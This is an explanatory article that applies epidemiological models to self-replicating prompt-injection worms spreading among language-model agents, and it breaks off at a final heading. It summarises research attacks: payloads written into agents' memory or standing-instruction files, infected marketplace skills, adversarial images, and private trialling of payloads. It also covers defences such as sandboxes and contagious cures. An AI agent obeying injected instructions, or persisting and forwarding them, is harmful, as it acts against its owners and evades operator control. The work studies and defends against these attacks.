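# How prompt-borne exploits among language-model agents differ from biological epidemics

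## What epidemic models assume and what a prompt-borne exploit is

A prompt-borne exploit is text that hijacks a language-model agent when the agent reads it. An agent is a language model that is connected to tools, memory and messages and acts on what it reads. Some exploits also make the hijacked agent send them to other agents, which they can then hijack too. Security researchers call such an exploit a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, and often describe its spread in terms from epidemiology, such as hosts, infections, reproduction numbers and herd immunity.

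Epidemiological formulas use the number of contacts and how often a contact transmits disease to predict whether outbreaks in a population will die out by themselves or can grow large. Epidemiologists developed these formulas for people and animals, which differ from one another, recover one at a time and catch diseases that nobody is deliberately altering. All three conditions can fail for language-model agents, so the assumptions behind the formulas matter here as much as the formulas themselves.

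### One infected email assistant

An email assistant might read a person's incoming mail, fetch relevant older messages, and write replies. Its language model receives the owner's instructions, the new message, and the older messages as text, and has no reliable way to identify which words have authority over it. A stranger can therefore send an email that mixes ordinary content with instructions for the assistant, which may follow them as though its owner had written them. This is called prompt injection, and the text that carries the instructions is the payload. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) notes that the OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications.

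Most injections stop at one victim, for example after making an assistant leak a file. A self-replicating payload also makes the assistant copy the payload into the mail it sends. A colleague's assistant reads that mail and does the same, and the payload spreads through the address books of people who may never have opened anything. For the chain to continue, the next assistant has to read the message, follow the instructions (its susceptibility is the probability that it does), and reproduce them well enough for them to work again.

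The infection is only text, either in the conversation the model is processing or in a store it will read later. It changes neither the assistant's program nor the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model behaves.

### The first demonstrations

The idea slightly predates its best-known demonstration. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early study of injection through outside content, included a mock-up in which an assistant fetched a prepared email, looked up its user's contacts and wrote a copy for each of them. The researchers supplied the email and contacts by hand, and the test stopped before any copy reached a second assistant. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (March 2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented what they described as the first worm aimed at systems of connected language-model applications. They named it Morris II, after the Morris worm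 that spread across the early internet in 1988.

Morris II can spread by two routes. On the first, the assistant stores an incoming message in the database it draws on for later replies, and the payload stays there until a new email causes the assistant to retrieve it and include it in a reply. On the second, the model's output determines what the program does next, and the payload steers that decision so that the assistant forwards the message at once. In epidemiological terms, the first route has a long latent period and the second has almost none. Cohen and colleagues ran everything on virtual machines on their own laptops, against an application they had written, with their own emails. For the updated experiments they used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In one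 configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. These experiments show that the exploit can pass from one assistant to another, but not how far it would spread on a public email system, where Morris II has never run.

Seven months later, Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied agents that work together rather than separate assistants. They built chains in which the first agent reads an email, a PDF or a web page and the others plan, summarise and edit. They compared a payload that copies itself with one that only passes an instruction to the next agent. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, the non-replicating payload had trouble getting past two agents, while the self-replicating one continued down the chain.

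Their second experiment looks much more like an epidemic. Populations of 10 to 50 agents, all running GPT-4o, talked in random pairs, and one agent began infected. The payload had reached every agent by turn 4.7 in the population of 10 and by turn 6.3 in the population of 20. Doubling the population added only 1.6 turns, roughly as expected of something that multiplies. The curve was logistic, with fast growth at first and then a slowdown as uninfected agents ran out. But the payload spread this way only when it also inflated the importance that the agents' memory assigned to it. Without that, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. The agents and their pattern of contact were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how well the payload stayed in memory. These results are consistent with an epidemic threshold between the two settings, but two settings are not enough to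 measure one.

Lee and Tiwari also found the older GPT-3.5 Turbo harder to infect than GPT-4o. Attacks on GPT-4o failed mostly because the model ignored the payload. GPT-3.5 Turbo seldom ignored it, but often took no useful action or copied the payload incorrectly. Such errors can limit transmission, and a more capable model loses that protection.

Researchers have since extended the list. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a chronological survey of such attacks, includes a worm against coding assistants from December 2025 and a self-replicating attack on ChatGPT from January 2026. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) carried a payload over three hops between different open-source agent frameworks, with no human action after the initial message. They withhold most of the details and many of the measurements while the frameworks' maintainers work on the flaws.

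### Two models of an epidemic

The oldest of the standard models sorts a population into three groups, and its name, SIR, is their initials. Susceptible hosts can catch the disease, infected hosts can pass it on, and removed hosts can do neither, because they have recovered with lasting immunity or have died. Write s, i and r for the three shares of the population. If each infected host makes β potentially infecting contacts per unit of time, with hosts picked at random, and recovers at rate γ, then

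ds/dt = −βsi,  di/dt = βsi − γi,  dr/dt = γi.

In the middle equation, the infected share grows as long as βs is larger than γ. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and whether the outbreak grows depends on the ratio β/γ. An infected host stays infected for a time 1/γ on average and infects β others per unit of time, so β/γ is the mean number of hosts it infects. This is the basic reproduction number, R0. The outbreak can grow if R0 is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

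Growth stops once s falls to 1/R0, so the herd immunity fraction is 1 − 1/R0. For a disease with R0 = 4, 75% of the population must be immune, which also protects the remaining quarter. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission*, which applies the formula to outbreaks in 16 American states, notes that the formula assumes everyone mixes equally with everyone else and that an imperfect vaccine raises the required coverage. At 95% efficacy, the required coverage rises from 75% to 79%.

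In *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) warn against treating R0 as a property of the pathogen, because it depends on how hosts behave and on the model used to estimate it. The warning applies equally to payloads. The same email has a different R0 among assistants that answer mail unasked than among assistants that wait for their owners' approval.

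The other standard model is SIS, in which a host that recovers immediately becomes susceptible again, so there is no removed group. The infection still dies out below the threshold, but above it the infection settles at a steady level and persists by reinfecting the same hosts. SIR describes a single season of influenza fairly well. SIS was long the usual choice for computer viruses, because cleaning a machine does not by itself protect it from the next infected file.

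### The threshold on a network

Real hosts have particular contacts rather than mixing at random, and some have many more contacts than others. Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, solved the SIR model for this case using the transmissibility, T, which is the probability that an infected host infects a given contact over the whole time it is infected. T summarizes the details of timing in a single number. Suppose an infected assistant sends a contact n messages, and each one succeeds independently with probability q. Then T = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Morris II reached one success in five in one configuration, and at that rate ten messages would give T = 0.89. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence, because if the recipient's model resists this payload, the tenth copy will fail as the first did.

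T alone does not settle whether an outbreak grows, since that also depends on how many further contacts each newly infected host has. Let k be a host's number of contacts and let angle brackets mean an average over all hosts, so that ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of contacts and ⟨k²⟩ the mean of its square. An infection travels along contacts, and a host with 100 contacts lies at the end of 100 of them, so the infection is 25 times as likely to arrive there as at a host with 4. Having arrived, it has k − 1 new directions to take, because one contact leads back to where it came from. Weighting k − 1 by k and averaging gives the branching factor,

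κ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩,

the mean number of further contacts of a host that the infection reaches through a contact. The reproduction number is then R = κT, and it equals 1 at the epidemic threshold,

T = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩).

This holds for a random network, in which each host has a given number of contacts but who is connected to whom is left to chance. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, calls the result exact for tree-like networks, which have no short loops. Newman checked it against simulations on 100,000 hosts. In one case the formula gave a threshold of 0.329 and the simulations gave 0.32, whereas a model with random mixing and the same average number of transmissions gave 0.558. Ignoring the network would have made the population look much safer than it was. *The structure and function of complex networks*, Newman's later review, gives a reason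 for caution in applying the formula to agents, because computer viruses usually spread over one-way contacts and the formula assumes that contacts run both ways.

The threshold approaches zero when a few hosts have very many contacts, because such hosts are both more likely to be infected and able to infect more others. A host's effect on ⟨k²⟩ therefore grows with the square of its contacts, while its effect on ⟨k⟩ grows only in proportion to them. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied SIS on idealised networks where ⟨k²⟩ is infinite, and Newman did so for SIR. In these networks any transmissibility above zero can sustain an epidemic, though no finite network of agents reaches this limit.

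An invented network gives these formulas some numbers. It has 10,000 agents. Of these, 98% are ordinary agents with 4 contacts each, and 2% are hubs with 100 each, such as an assistant that handles the mail of a whole department. The connections are otherwise random. Then

⟨k⟩ = 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.92,

⟨k²⟩ = 0.98 × 16 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 215.68,

and κ = 209.76 / 5.92, or about 35.4. The threshold is T = 0.028. A payload that infects fewer than three contacts in a hundred can therefore still sustain itself. If every agent had 6 contacts, the threshold would be 1/5, about seven times as high, although the average number of contacts would hardly differ. The hubs make the difference: they are one agent in fifty, and a third of all contacts lead to one.

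Newman's equations also give the size of outbreaks on either side of the threshold. In a very large network with these proportions, an outbreak from one random agent infects 1.4 agents on average at T = 0.02 and 22 at T = 0.028, just below the critical value. At T = 0.1 the reproduction number is 3.5, and an outbreak that takes off reaches about 17% of all agents, including 98% of the hubs but only 15% of the others. Ruling out such an outbreak by immunising agents at random would mean immunising 1 − 1/3.5, or about 72%, of them. That is more than four times as many as the outbreak would infect, because most agents chosen at random are not hubs and contribute little to the spread.

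### Four assumptions, and what a reset does

All of this arithmetic assumes that hosts vary independently. Newman lets the chance of transmission differ between pairs of hosts and shows that only the average, T, matters, provided that each pair's value is drawn independently. Agents that run the same model do not meet this condition. Suppose a payload succeeds 5% of the time on average. On the example network, with independent agents, R is about 1.8 and every such payload has some chance of a moderate outbreak. But the same 5% could mean that one payload in twenty works on every agent and the other nineteen work on none. In that case, the one that works spreads to every agent it can reach, and the rest do not spread at all. This tendency of agents to be vulnerable or resistant to the same payload together is called correlated susceptibility, and it cannot be detected from the average success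 rate.

Epidemiologists have met a mild form of this problem. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, showed that Newman's treatment wrongly ignores correlation between a host's transmissions. A host that stays infected for longer is more likely to infect each of its contacts, so its transmissions are correlated even when hosts' infectious periods are drawn independently. In their counterexample each host has two contacts, and in the extreme case half the hosts recover immediately while the other half stay infectious long enough to be certain of infecting both contacts. The first host then infects nobody with probability 1/2, but Newman's method gives 1/4. Correcting the mistake changes the probability that an outbreak takes off and the distribution of outbreak sizes, but not the epidemic threshold or the final size of an epidemic. That result applies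 to correlation within a single host's transmissions. A shared model is a much stronger condition because it correlates the whole population.

The models also assume that hosts acquire immunity individually. In SIR, each host enters the removed group through its own infection, and a vaccination campaign adds people one by one, so it makes sense to ask what fraction must be immune to stop the spread. The provider of a language model can change the model or the filter in front of it for all its users at about the same time. Such an update may raise the immune fraction from almost zero to almost one, and it is then more useful to ask how far the payload spread beforehand.

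The formulas above hold T constant. Models that let a pathogen change usually have mutations arise at random, whether or not they would defeat a particular vaccine, and selection then determines which ones spread. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, sees which payloads the defence stops and rewrites the next one accordingly, so T can rise just after a defence has lowered it.

Epidemic models also assume that infection enters the network at random. Newman calculates the size of outbreaks that begin at a randomly chosen host. On the example network, 49 in 50 of these outbreaks start at an ordinary agent with four contacts, and they often die out before reaching a hub. An attacker who can choose the seed, the agent infected from outside, has no reason to choose it at random.

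An infected agent can recover when an operator resets it by clearing its conversation and memory and starting it again. The agent is then clean but just as susceptible as before, because it still runs the model that followed the payload the first time. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, includes this in an epidemic model of agents. The host in the model is a single agent session, which can return from recovered to susceptible after a reset, so recovery brings no permanent immunity. In a uniform population, R0 is the number of times an infected session hands its state to another, multiplied by the probability that the recipient adopts it, which is the same kind of product as κT. The study treats R0 as a quantity to estimate for each deployment and notes that shared model versions can make failures cluster.

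Agents therefore fit SIS better than SIR between central updates. The history of computer viruses suggests that this can last for months. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined reports on 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 and found typical lifetimes of six to fourteen months. A remedy was usually on sale within days or weeks of the first report, but many machines went without it.

Neither the SIR nor the SIS model represents the stored data that agents read. Zha and Wang built their worm around files that an agent writes in one session and loads automatically in a later one. Such a file is a reservoir because it can hold the payload while no agent is infected. If an operator resets all the agents at once, the number of infected hosts falls to zero, which ends the outbreak in both models. In practice, the outbreak can start again when an agent loads a file that holds the payload.

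## Agent Smith: a population that runs one model

Lee and Tiwari's largest population had 50 agents. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million, nearly always with every agent running the same small open model, LLaVA-1.5, which accepts pictures as well as text. The payload was a picture rather than a written instruction, but it spread in the same sense, because an agent that held it misbehaved and passed it on.

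### A picture that spreads through chats

Each agent had an invented character, a record of its last three exchanges and an album of ten pictures. In every round, a program randomly divided the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them off. The questioner used a retrieval program to pick the picture in its album closest to a written description, then sent it to its partner with a question. The partner answered and added the picture to its own album.

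The infectious picture looked ordinary, but Gu and colleagues had altered it slightly so that the retrieval program would favour it over the rest of the album and the model would respond to it with a harmful sentence chosen in advance. A questioner that held the picture therefore usually sent it on. An agent could recover only when the infectious picture became the oldest in a full album and a new arrival displaced it.

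With 256 agents and one infected at the start, between 88% and 94% had produced the harmful sentence by round 16, and more than 99% by round 24. With a million agents, 96% were infected in round 22 and almost all before round 32. The researchers started the million-agent run with 1,024 infected agents to save computing time, although the paper's summary describes an outbreak from a single agent. Even with that shortcut, 32 rounds at that size take eight data-centre processors nearly a month.

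For comparison, Gu and colleagues also tried plain prompt injection, with the instructions either written as text or printed on a picture. Neither infected any agents. Lee and Tiwari later got text instructions to spread among agents running GPT-4o, so the failure may be due more to LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, than to the use of text.

In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) repeated the attack with 128 agents, four of them infected at the start. Without a defence, the picture had infected all 128 by round 24 on LLaVA-1.5 and three other models. The infection figures for two of those models, InternVL2 and InstructBLIP, are identical to two decimal places throughout. That is unlikely for separate runs, so there may be fewer independent confirmations than it seems. All four models are small open ones from 2023 and 2024, and in both studies the attacker had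 full knowledge of the model. The results are therefore poor evidence of how easily someone could infect a current commercial model, but much better evidence of what happens once a payload works against a model that every agent shares.

### The growth condition

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with one equation. Let p be the share of agents that carry the picture, β the probability that an infected questioner infects an uninfected partner, and γ the probability that an infected agent loses the picture in a given round. Then

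p(t+1) = p + ½βp(1 − p) − γp.

A random pair has an infected questioner and an uninfected answerer with probability p(1 − p). The factor of ½ appears because there is one pair for every two agents.

At the start p is tiny, so 1 − p is close to 1 and each round multiplies p by about 1 + β/2 − γ. The infection grows if this factor is above 1, which means β > 2γ. This is the SIS model again, with β/2 in place of β because an infected agent asks the question only half the time. The reproduction number is R0 = β/(2γ). Above the threshold, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, where new infections balance recoveries. For example, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1 give R0 = 4 and a steady level of 75%.

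Growth is fastest at β = 1 and γ = 0, when the infected share rises by half each round. At that rate, an infection starting with one agent in a million would reach every agent in about 34 rounds, because 1.5³⁴ is about a million. The full equation, which accounts for the slowdown as uninfected partners run out, gives an infected share of 57% in round 34 and 96% in round 39.

The same equation closely matches the million-agent run. With one agent in 1,024 infected at the start, it gives 96.25% infected after 22 rounds, and the simulation gave 96.23%. The picture must have passed from agent to agent almost without fail. Starting with a single infected agent would have taken only about 17 more rounds to reach the same share, and another thousandfold increase in population would add about 17 again.

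A rough calculation shows why the growth condition was easy to meet. An agent receives a new picture only when it answers, which is every second round on average. An album of ten therefore keeps a picture for about 20 rounds, so γ is about 1/20 and the infection grows if β is above 1/10. For an album of two, γ is about 1/4 and β has to exceed 1/2. The infection still grew with albums of two, but more slowly. By round 16 it had infected 44–56% of the agents, compared with 78–90% for albums of ten.

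The equation also underestimates the steady level of infection when albums are small. With γ = 1/4 the infected share should never pass 50%, but it reached 90% by about round 23. Once infection is common, an agent's partners keep sending it new copies of the picture before its album drops the old one, so recovery becomes rarer as the outbreak grows. The threshold is unaffected because it depends on the early rounds, when agents hardly ever receive repeat copies.

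### The same average with independent and shared susceptibility

In these simulations the picture worked on almost every agent. The example network of 10,000 agents, which has a branching factor of 35.4, can show how much correlated susceptibility matters for payloads that usually fail. Suppose that an infected agent would infect half of its contacts if they were all susceptible (T = 0.5 among susceptible agents), and that the average payload works on an agent with probability 0.05.

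If agents are susceptible independently of one another, every payload finds about one agent in twenty susceptible. Then

R = 35.4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.89,

and outbreaks die out. One infected agent leads to an outbreak of 2.3 agents on average, itself included.

If all the agents share one susceptibility, R is 35.4 × 0.5 = 17.7 for 5% of payloads and zero for the other 95%. The average over payloads is still 0.89. However, by Newman's equations, a working payload has about a 90% chance of taking off from a randomly chosen agent, and an outbreak that takes off reaches about 90% of the population. The average over all payloads is therefore roughly 400 infected agents per payload instead of 2.3.

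The averages of R match but the averages of damage differ, because the size of an outbreak is far from proportional to R. Doubling R may add a handful of infections if it stays below the threshold, but can add thousands if it crosses it.

Real populations lie between these extremes. Agents that run the same model still have different instructions, tools and memories, and different models may respond differently to the same payload. If a share s of the agents is susceptible to a particular payload, and those agents are spread randomly over the network, then R = κTs. In the example, R is above 1 when s is above 1/17.7, or 5.6%. The epidemic threshold applies to each payload separately, so the risk depends on the share of payloads to which more than 5.6% of the agents are susceptible. That share could be zero or one in twenty with the same average R of 0.89.

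An attacker can also try more than once. If each payload has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An attacker with a copy of the model can run these trials in private and release only the payload that succeeded. Similarly, Gu and colleagues prepared their picture using chats from a population of 64 agents, then released it among agents with other characters and albums, where it also worked.

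Shared susceptibility makes testing harder for the defender. Trying one payload on a thousand identical agents gives hardly more information than trying it on one, so a test needs many different payloads. If each payload independently has a 5% chance of working, there is still a 36% chance that 20 of them all fail and the population looks safe.

One experiment suggests that mixing models does little to protect a population if the attacker can prepare for every model in it. Gu and colleagues ran a population in which half the agents used LLaVA-1.5 and half used InstructBLIP. A picture designed against both models infected almost all the agents in both halves. The run doesn't show how well a picture designed against only one of the models would have worked on the other.

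### A contagious cure

Gu and colleagues proposed β ≤ 2γ as the target for a defence and left open how to reach it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, tried to reach it with a contagious cure. Their defender controls only a few agents and has a language model inspect what those agents say. When an answer looks harmful, the defender uses the picture that provoked it to make a second picture, the cure. The retrieval program selects the cure over the infectious picture, and the model responds to the cure normally. Agents then pass the cure to one another in their ordinary chats, and each is protected until the cure drops out of its album. In a simplified version of the epidemic model, Wu and colleagues prove that the infection disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the infectious picture converts cured ones.

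The cure, like the attack, relies on all the agents retrieving and interpreting pictures in the same way, so one picture can protect the whole population.

With four defended agents among 128, the infected share fell to between 0% and 3% by round 50. But by round 32 the picture had already infected 84–92% of the agents at some point, compared with 94–100% without the cure. The defender cannot make a cure until the infection reaches a defended agent and produces an answer that the inspector flags as harmful, and by then the outbreak is well under way. Defending 16 agents led to an earlier cure and cut the peak infected share to about 40%.

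Wu and colleagues also let an attacker respond in round 65 by releasing a new infectious picture made from the cure, which caused a second wave with a lower peak than the first. They argue that the defender always has the easier task, because an infectious picture must both be retrieved ahead of other pictures and provoke harm, while a cure only has to be retrieved. If so, every new infectious picture has a cure, but it would come too late to protect agents infected before it arrives.

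### The objection that a cure makes agents alike

Ma and colleagues object that the cure suppresses the infection without returning the agents to normal. A cured agent keeps bringing up one picture in its album because retrieval favours it over the others. Once the cure has spread everywhere, the agents all tend to talk about the same thing. Wu and colleagues had conceded part of this in their own paper, warning of "monotonous conversation topics" and of information that the cure cannot bring back.

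Ma and colleagues measured the effect using the entropy of the retrieved pictures, which is high when agents choose many different pictures about equally often and zero when they all choose the same one. Over 64 rounds on LLaVA-1.5, a population with the cure accumulated 41–60% of the entropy of an unattacked population, while an infected population with no defence accumulated 27–29%. The cure therefore narrowed the choice of pictures considerably, but not to the single picture that their theoretical argument predicts in the long run.

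Their evidence on what the agents said is weaker. The cured agents' chats drifted in meaning from those of the unattacked population, but on average they were about as varied. Wu and colleagues gave the agents separate test questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers, and the grades recovered as the cure spread. An operator who only needs the agents to answer questions might accept the loss of variety, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a population meant to explore different ideas.

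Ma and colleagues instead propose foresight-guided defence, which treats each agent separately. Before a real chat, the agent simulates several chats between invented characters, all drawing on its own album. Different characters should choose different pictures and say different things. If they keep choosing the same picture and their words converge, the defence treats the agent as infected. A sudden change since the last check points to the newest picture, which the defence deletes. Otherwise, it repeatedly splits the album in half and tests each part to narrow down where the infectious picture is. In the growth condition, this raises γ without adding anything contagious.

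At most seven of the 128 agents (5.47%) were ever infected under this defence, and in most settings it removed the picture before the first chat. On LLaVA-1.5 the entropy stayed at the level of the unattacked population. In a separate test, the purge removed 97.7% of the infectious pictures but also deleted about a fifth of the harmless ones, and the diagnosis wrongly flagged 6–7% of clean agents. The simulated chats also take computing time.

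The comparison with Cowpox is somewhat uneven, because this defence has to run on every agent and Cowpox needs access to only a few. This defence also leaves susceptibility correlated, because every agent applies the same test with the same limits. A picture that passes the test in one agent would probably pass it in most. Ma and colleagues argue that such a picture would be hard to make, because a payload that reliably produces one harmful response can hardly produce varied responses too, but they report no experiment in which an attacker tried to make one.

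## AgentWorm: infection rates on five models and the reproduction number drawn from them

The agents in *Agent Smith* did little except chat and exchange pictures. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program that people already use to turn a language model into a personal agent with access to their files, a command line and messaging services. The project counted more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. An earlier version of the paper called the worm ClawWorm.

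Each OpenClaw agent has a file of standing instructions, which the program loads into the model's context at the start of every session without checking who wrote them. The worm prompts an agent to copy its payload into this file. From then on, the agent carries out the payload's commands when it restarts and adds the payload to its messages in shared channels, where other agents read it.

### 2,250 attempts at infection

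Zhang and colleagues tested five models and three routes of infection. An infected agent could share a link to a web page that held the payload, recommend an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace of "skills", or send the payload as text in a message. The three types of payload gathered information about the host computer, wasted its resources, or fetched further commands from the attacker. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of model, route and payload type, for a total of 2,250. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns, and they reset everything between trials.

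A trial counted as a success if the target stored the payload, executed it after a restart, and then included it in a reply to a harmless message. By this standard, 63% of trials succeeded.

| Model | Web page | Skill marketplace | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
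| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The models differed widely in how they responded to web pages and messages, but four of the five were almost equally vulnerable through the marketplace. GLM-5 usually resisted another agent's request to change its instructions, but made the same change when it was part of a skill's set-up procedure. A population that mixes these four models would therefore have little protection against infection through the marketplace.

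In Zhang and colleagues' trials, the success rate varied with the payload, although they conclude that it depends on the route and not the payload. When sent by direct message to GLM-5, the information-gathering payload succeeded in 62% of trials and the command-fetching payload in only 16%. When sent through a web page, the command-fetching payload succeeded more often than the resource-wasting one against Minimax-M2.5 (90% versus 42%) but less often against DeepSeek-V3.2 (60% versus 88%). Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance with 50 trials each, so a single number can't describe a model's susceptibility, even within one experiment.

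All the agents ran on one computer and talked through a simulated channel with no other traffic. Zhang and colleagues expect lower infection rates in real use, where agents must also attend to other messages, owners may notice odd requests, and some operators choose stricter settings.

### After the infection

In a separate test, the payload was still in the instruction files of all 90 infected agents after five restarts, so an infected agent stays infected until somebody cleans it. On average, the agents executed the payload again at 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

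Some agents spread the payload without executing it. Kimi-K2.5 agents stored it in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but executed it in only 48%, because the model often refused to run the commands after a restart. Zhang and colleagues compare such agents to people who carry a disease without symptoms.

Agents that pass on a payload without executing it can make a defence look better than it is. When the researchers blocked the commands that the payloads needed, execution fell to zero, and so did the overall success rate, which counts only trials with execution. This prevented the immediate harm but hardly affected the spread. Agents still stored the payload in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. An epidemic model should therefore use the share of agents that pass the payload on, which for Kimi-K2.5 is 55% rather than the 40% in the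 table.

A sandbox, which discards an agent's file changes at the end of the session, stopped storage, execution and spread in every trial. None of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read enabled it. Warnings in the agent's instructions helped less. The strictest, an instruction never to change its own files at a stranger's request, reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%.

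Zhang and colleagues also tested the worm on chains of up to five hops. It travelled an average of 4.8 hops through the marketplace, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 by direct message. The success rate per hop was 96% through the marketplace and 74% by direct message. On the marketplace and web routes, agents pass on a pointer to one stored copy, which stays intact. In a direct message, the model has to write the payload out again, and the instructions become vaguer and less authoritative each time.

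Using a single reproduction number means assuming that the payload is equally contagious in every generation. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, instead measures the probability of infection at each hop, since rewriting may weaken or improve the payload.

### From a success rate to a reproduction number

Zhang and colleagues project what the worm would do in a population of 40,000 agents. Each infected agent meets k = 5 peers per cycle of interaction and infects each of them with probability a, the model's overall success rate. At the start, when nearly every peer is susceptible, the expected number of new infections per infected agent in one cycle is

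β = k × a.

The number the paper calls R0 is 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. The paper uses an SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) epidemic model in which operators clean a share γ = 0.05 of infected agents each cycle.

The researchers run the model in continuous time. If every infected agent adds β more in a cycle, the number of infected agents grows by a factor of 1 + β, and the continuous rate that produces the same growth is ln(1 + β). The cleaning rate becomes −ln(1 − γ) by the same reasoning. New infections and cleaning then balance when the infected share is

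1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + β).

This share is 1 − 0.051/1.099, or about 95%, for Kimi-K2.5 and about 97% for Minimax-M2.5. If operators clean half of the infected agents in every cycle, the shares fall to 37% and 58%.

The arithmetic is correct, but 2.0 and 4.2 are not basic reproduction numbers in the usual sense, which *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2026) says covers a host's "entire infectious period". With 5% cleaned per cycle, an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average. In the model, R0 corresponds to the ratio of the two continuous rates, which is 21 for Kimi-K2.5 and 32 for Minimax-M2.5. Zhang and colleagues also report this range, as the model's epidemic threshold ratio, but they use the label R0 for 2.0 and 4.2.

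The number per cycle would equal R0 if an infected agent had only one cycle to infect others. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses such a model for language-model agents in financial markets, with one chance of infection for each of k contacts. AgentWorm's payload survived every restart, so a single-cycle model describes it poorly.

Confusing new infections per cycle with R0 can lead to the wrong prediction about whether an outbreak will die out. Suppose agents meet one peer per cycle instead of five, and the success rate is the 63% average. An infected agent then causes 0.63 new infections per cycle. If this were R0, it would be below the threshold of 1 and the outbreak would die out. But in the same model, the agent causes about 9.5 infections over its whole infected period, and the infected share settles near 90%.

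### New peers or the same ones

A lifetime figure of 21 or 32 depends on an infected agent meeting five new peers in each of 20 cycles, or 100 in total. Many real agents deal mostly with the same few people and agents.

Suppose instead that every agent keeps the same five contacts on an otherwise random network. Then κ = 4, one fewer than the number of contacts, and R cannot exceed 4 however long the infection lasts. If a peer that resists once will always resist, the transmissibility is the success rate, and R is 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4 × 0.84 ≈ 3.4 for Minimax-M2.5. If each attempt is independent, nearly every contact is eventually infected and R approaches 4 for both models.

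The worm can still spread in all these cases, since R is above 1, but it would be much easier to stop. To bring R down to 1, a defence has to prevent a share 1 − 1/R of transmissions, which is 95% if R is 21 and only 38% if R is 1.6.

Large shared channels make the problem worse. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that when every agent reads a forum, one post there reaches the whole population except its author. Five peers may be far too few for agents that share busy channels, although a second post to the same channel reaches the same readers again.

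*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured reproduction numbers in simulated outbreaks instead of projecting them. It also used OpenClaw, but its agents read and wrote files that their owners exchanged and never contacted one another. An outside service run by the attacker restored the payload's wording in each new file. In runs with 30 agents, those infected early passed the infection to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. The number fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out.

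Infections in these runs grew roughly linearly, by about one agent every two time steps, rather than exponentially, as in the AgentWorm projection. In the study's smaller runs, only 18% to 55% of the files that clean agents read contained the payload, depending on the model, but agents that read it adopted it in 69% to 100% of cases. The spread therefore depended more on how often agents encountered the payload than on how well they resisted it. The contact rate is the part of the AgentWorm calculation with the least evidence behind it.

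### One rate for every agent

The projection also assumes that every agent is equally likely to infect its peers and to catch the payload. In the 30-agent runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Chance alone would produce some of this imbalance. Each infection has only one source, so over a complete outbreak infected agents must cause slightly less than one further infection each on average. With purely random variation around that average, about 40% of them would infect nobody. The rest of the imbalance reflects differences in contact. Each of the three largest spreaders was the agent whose files had the most readers in its run.

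Susceptibility hardly depended on how well connected an agent was. Among agents with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others eventually became infected. All the agents in a run used the same model, so a single run could not show differences between models.

For a population with several models, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* replaces the single rate with a matrix. Each entry is the expected number of new infections that an infected agent of one class causes in the same or another class. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which infections eventually multiply each generation, replaces R. The study's numbers are invented for illustration, but the AgentWorm rates can fill a similar matrix if one assumes that infection depends only on the recipient's model.

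If half the agents in a population run Minimax-M2.5 and half run Kimi-K2.5, an infected agent that meets five random peers per cycle infects an average of 2.5 × 0.84 = 2.1 Minimax agents and 2.5 × 0.40 = 1.0 Kimi agents. The reproduction number is 3.1, the same as the average success rate of 62% gives. But if agents meet only others that run the same model, as they might when each company uses one supplier, the reproduction number is 4.2, and the early outbreak grows as fast as it would in a population of Minimax agents alone. The average success rate therefore underestimates early growth when the most susceptible agents cluster together.

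Averaging over routes and payloads is another source of error, because an attacker does not choose among them at random. GLM-5's overall rate of 56% gives 2.8 infections per cycle, but its marketplace rate of 90% gives 4.5. The least successful combination, the command-fetching payload sent by direct message, gives 0.8.

### What the retries reveal

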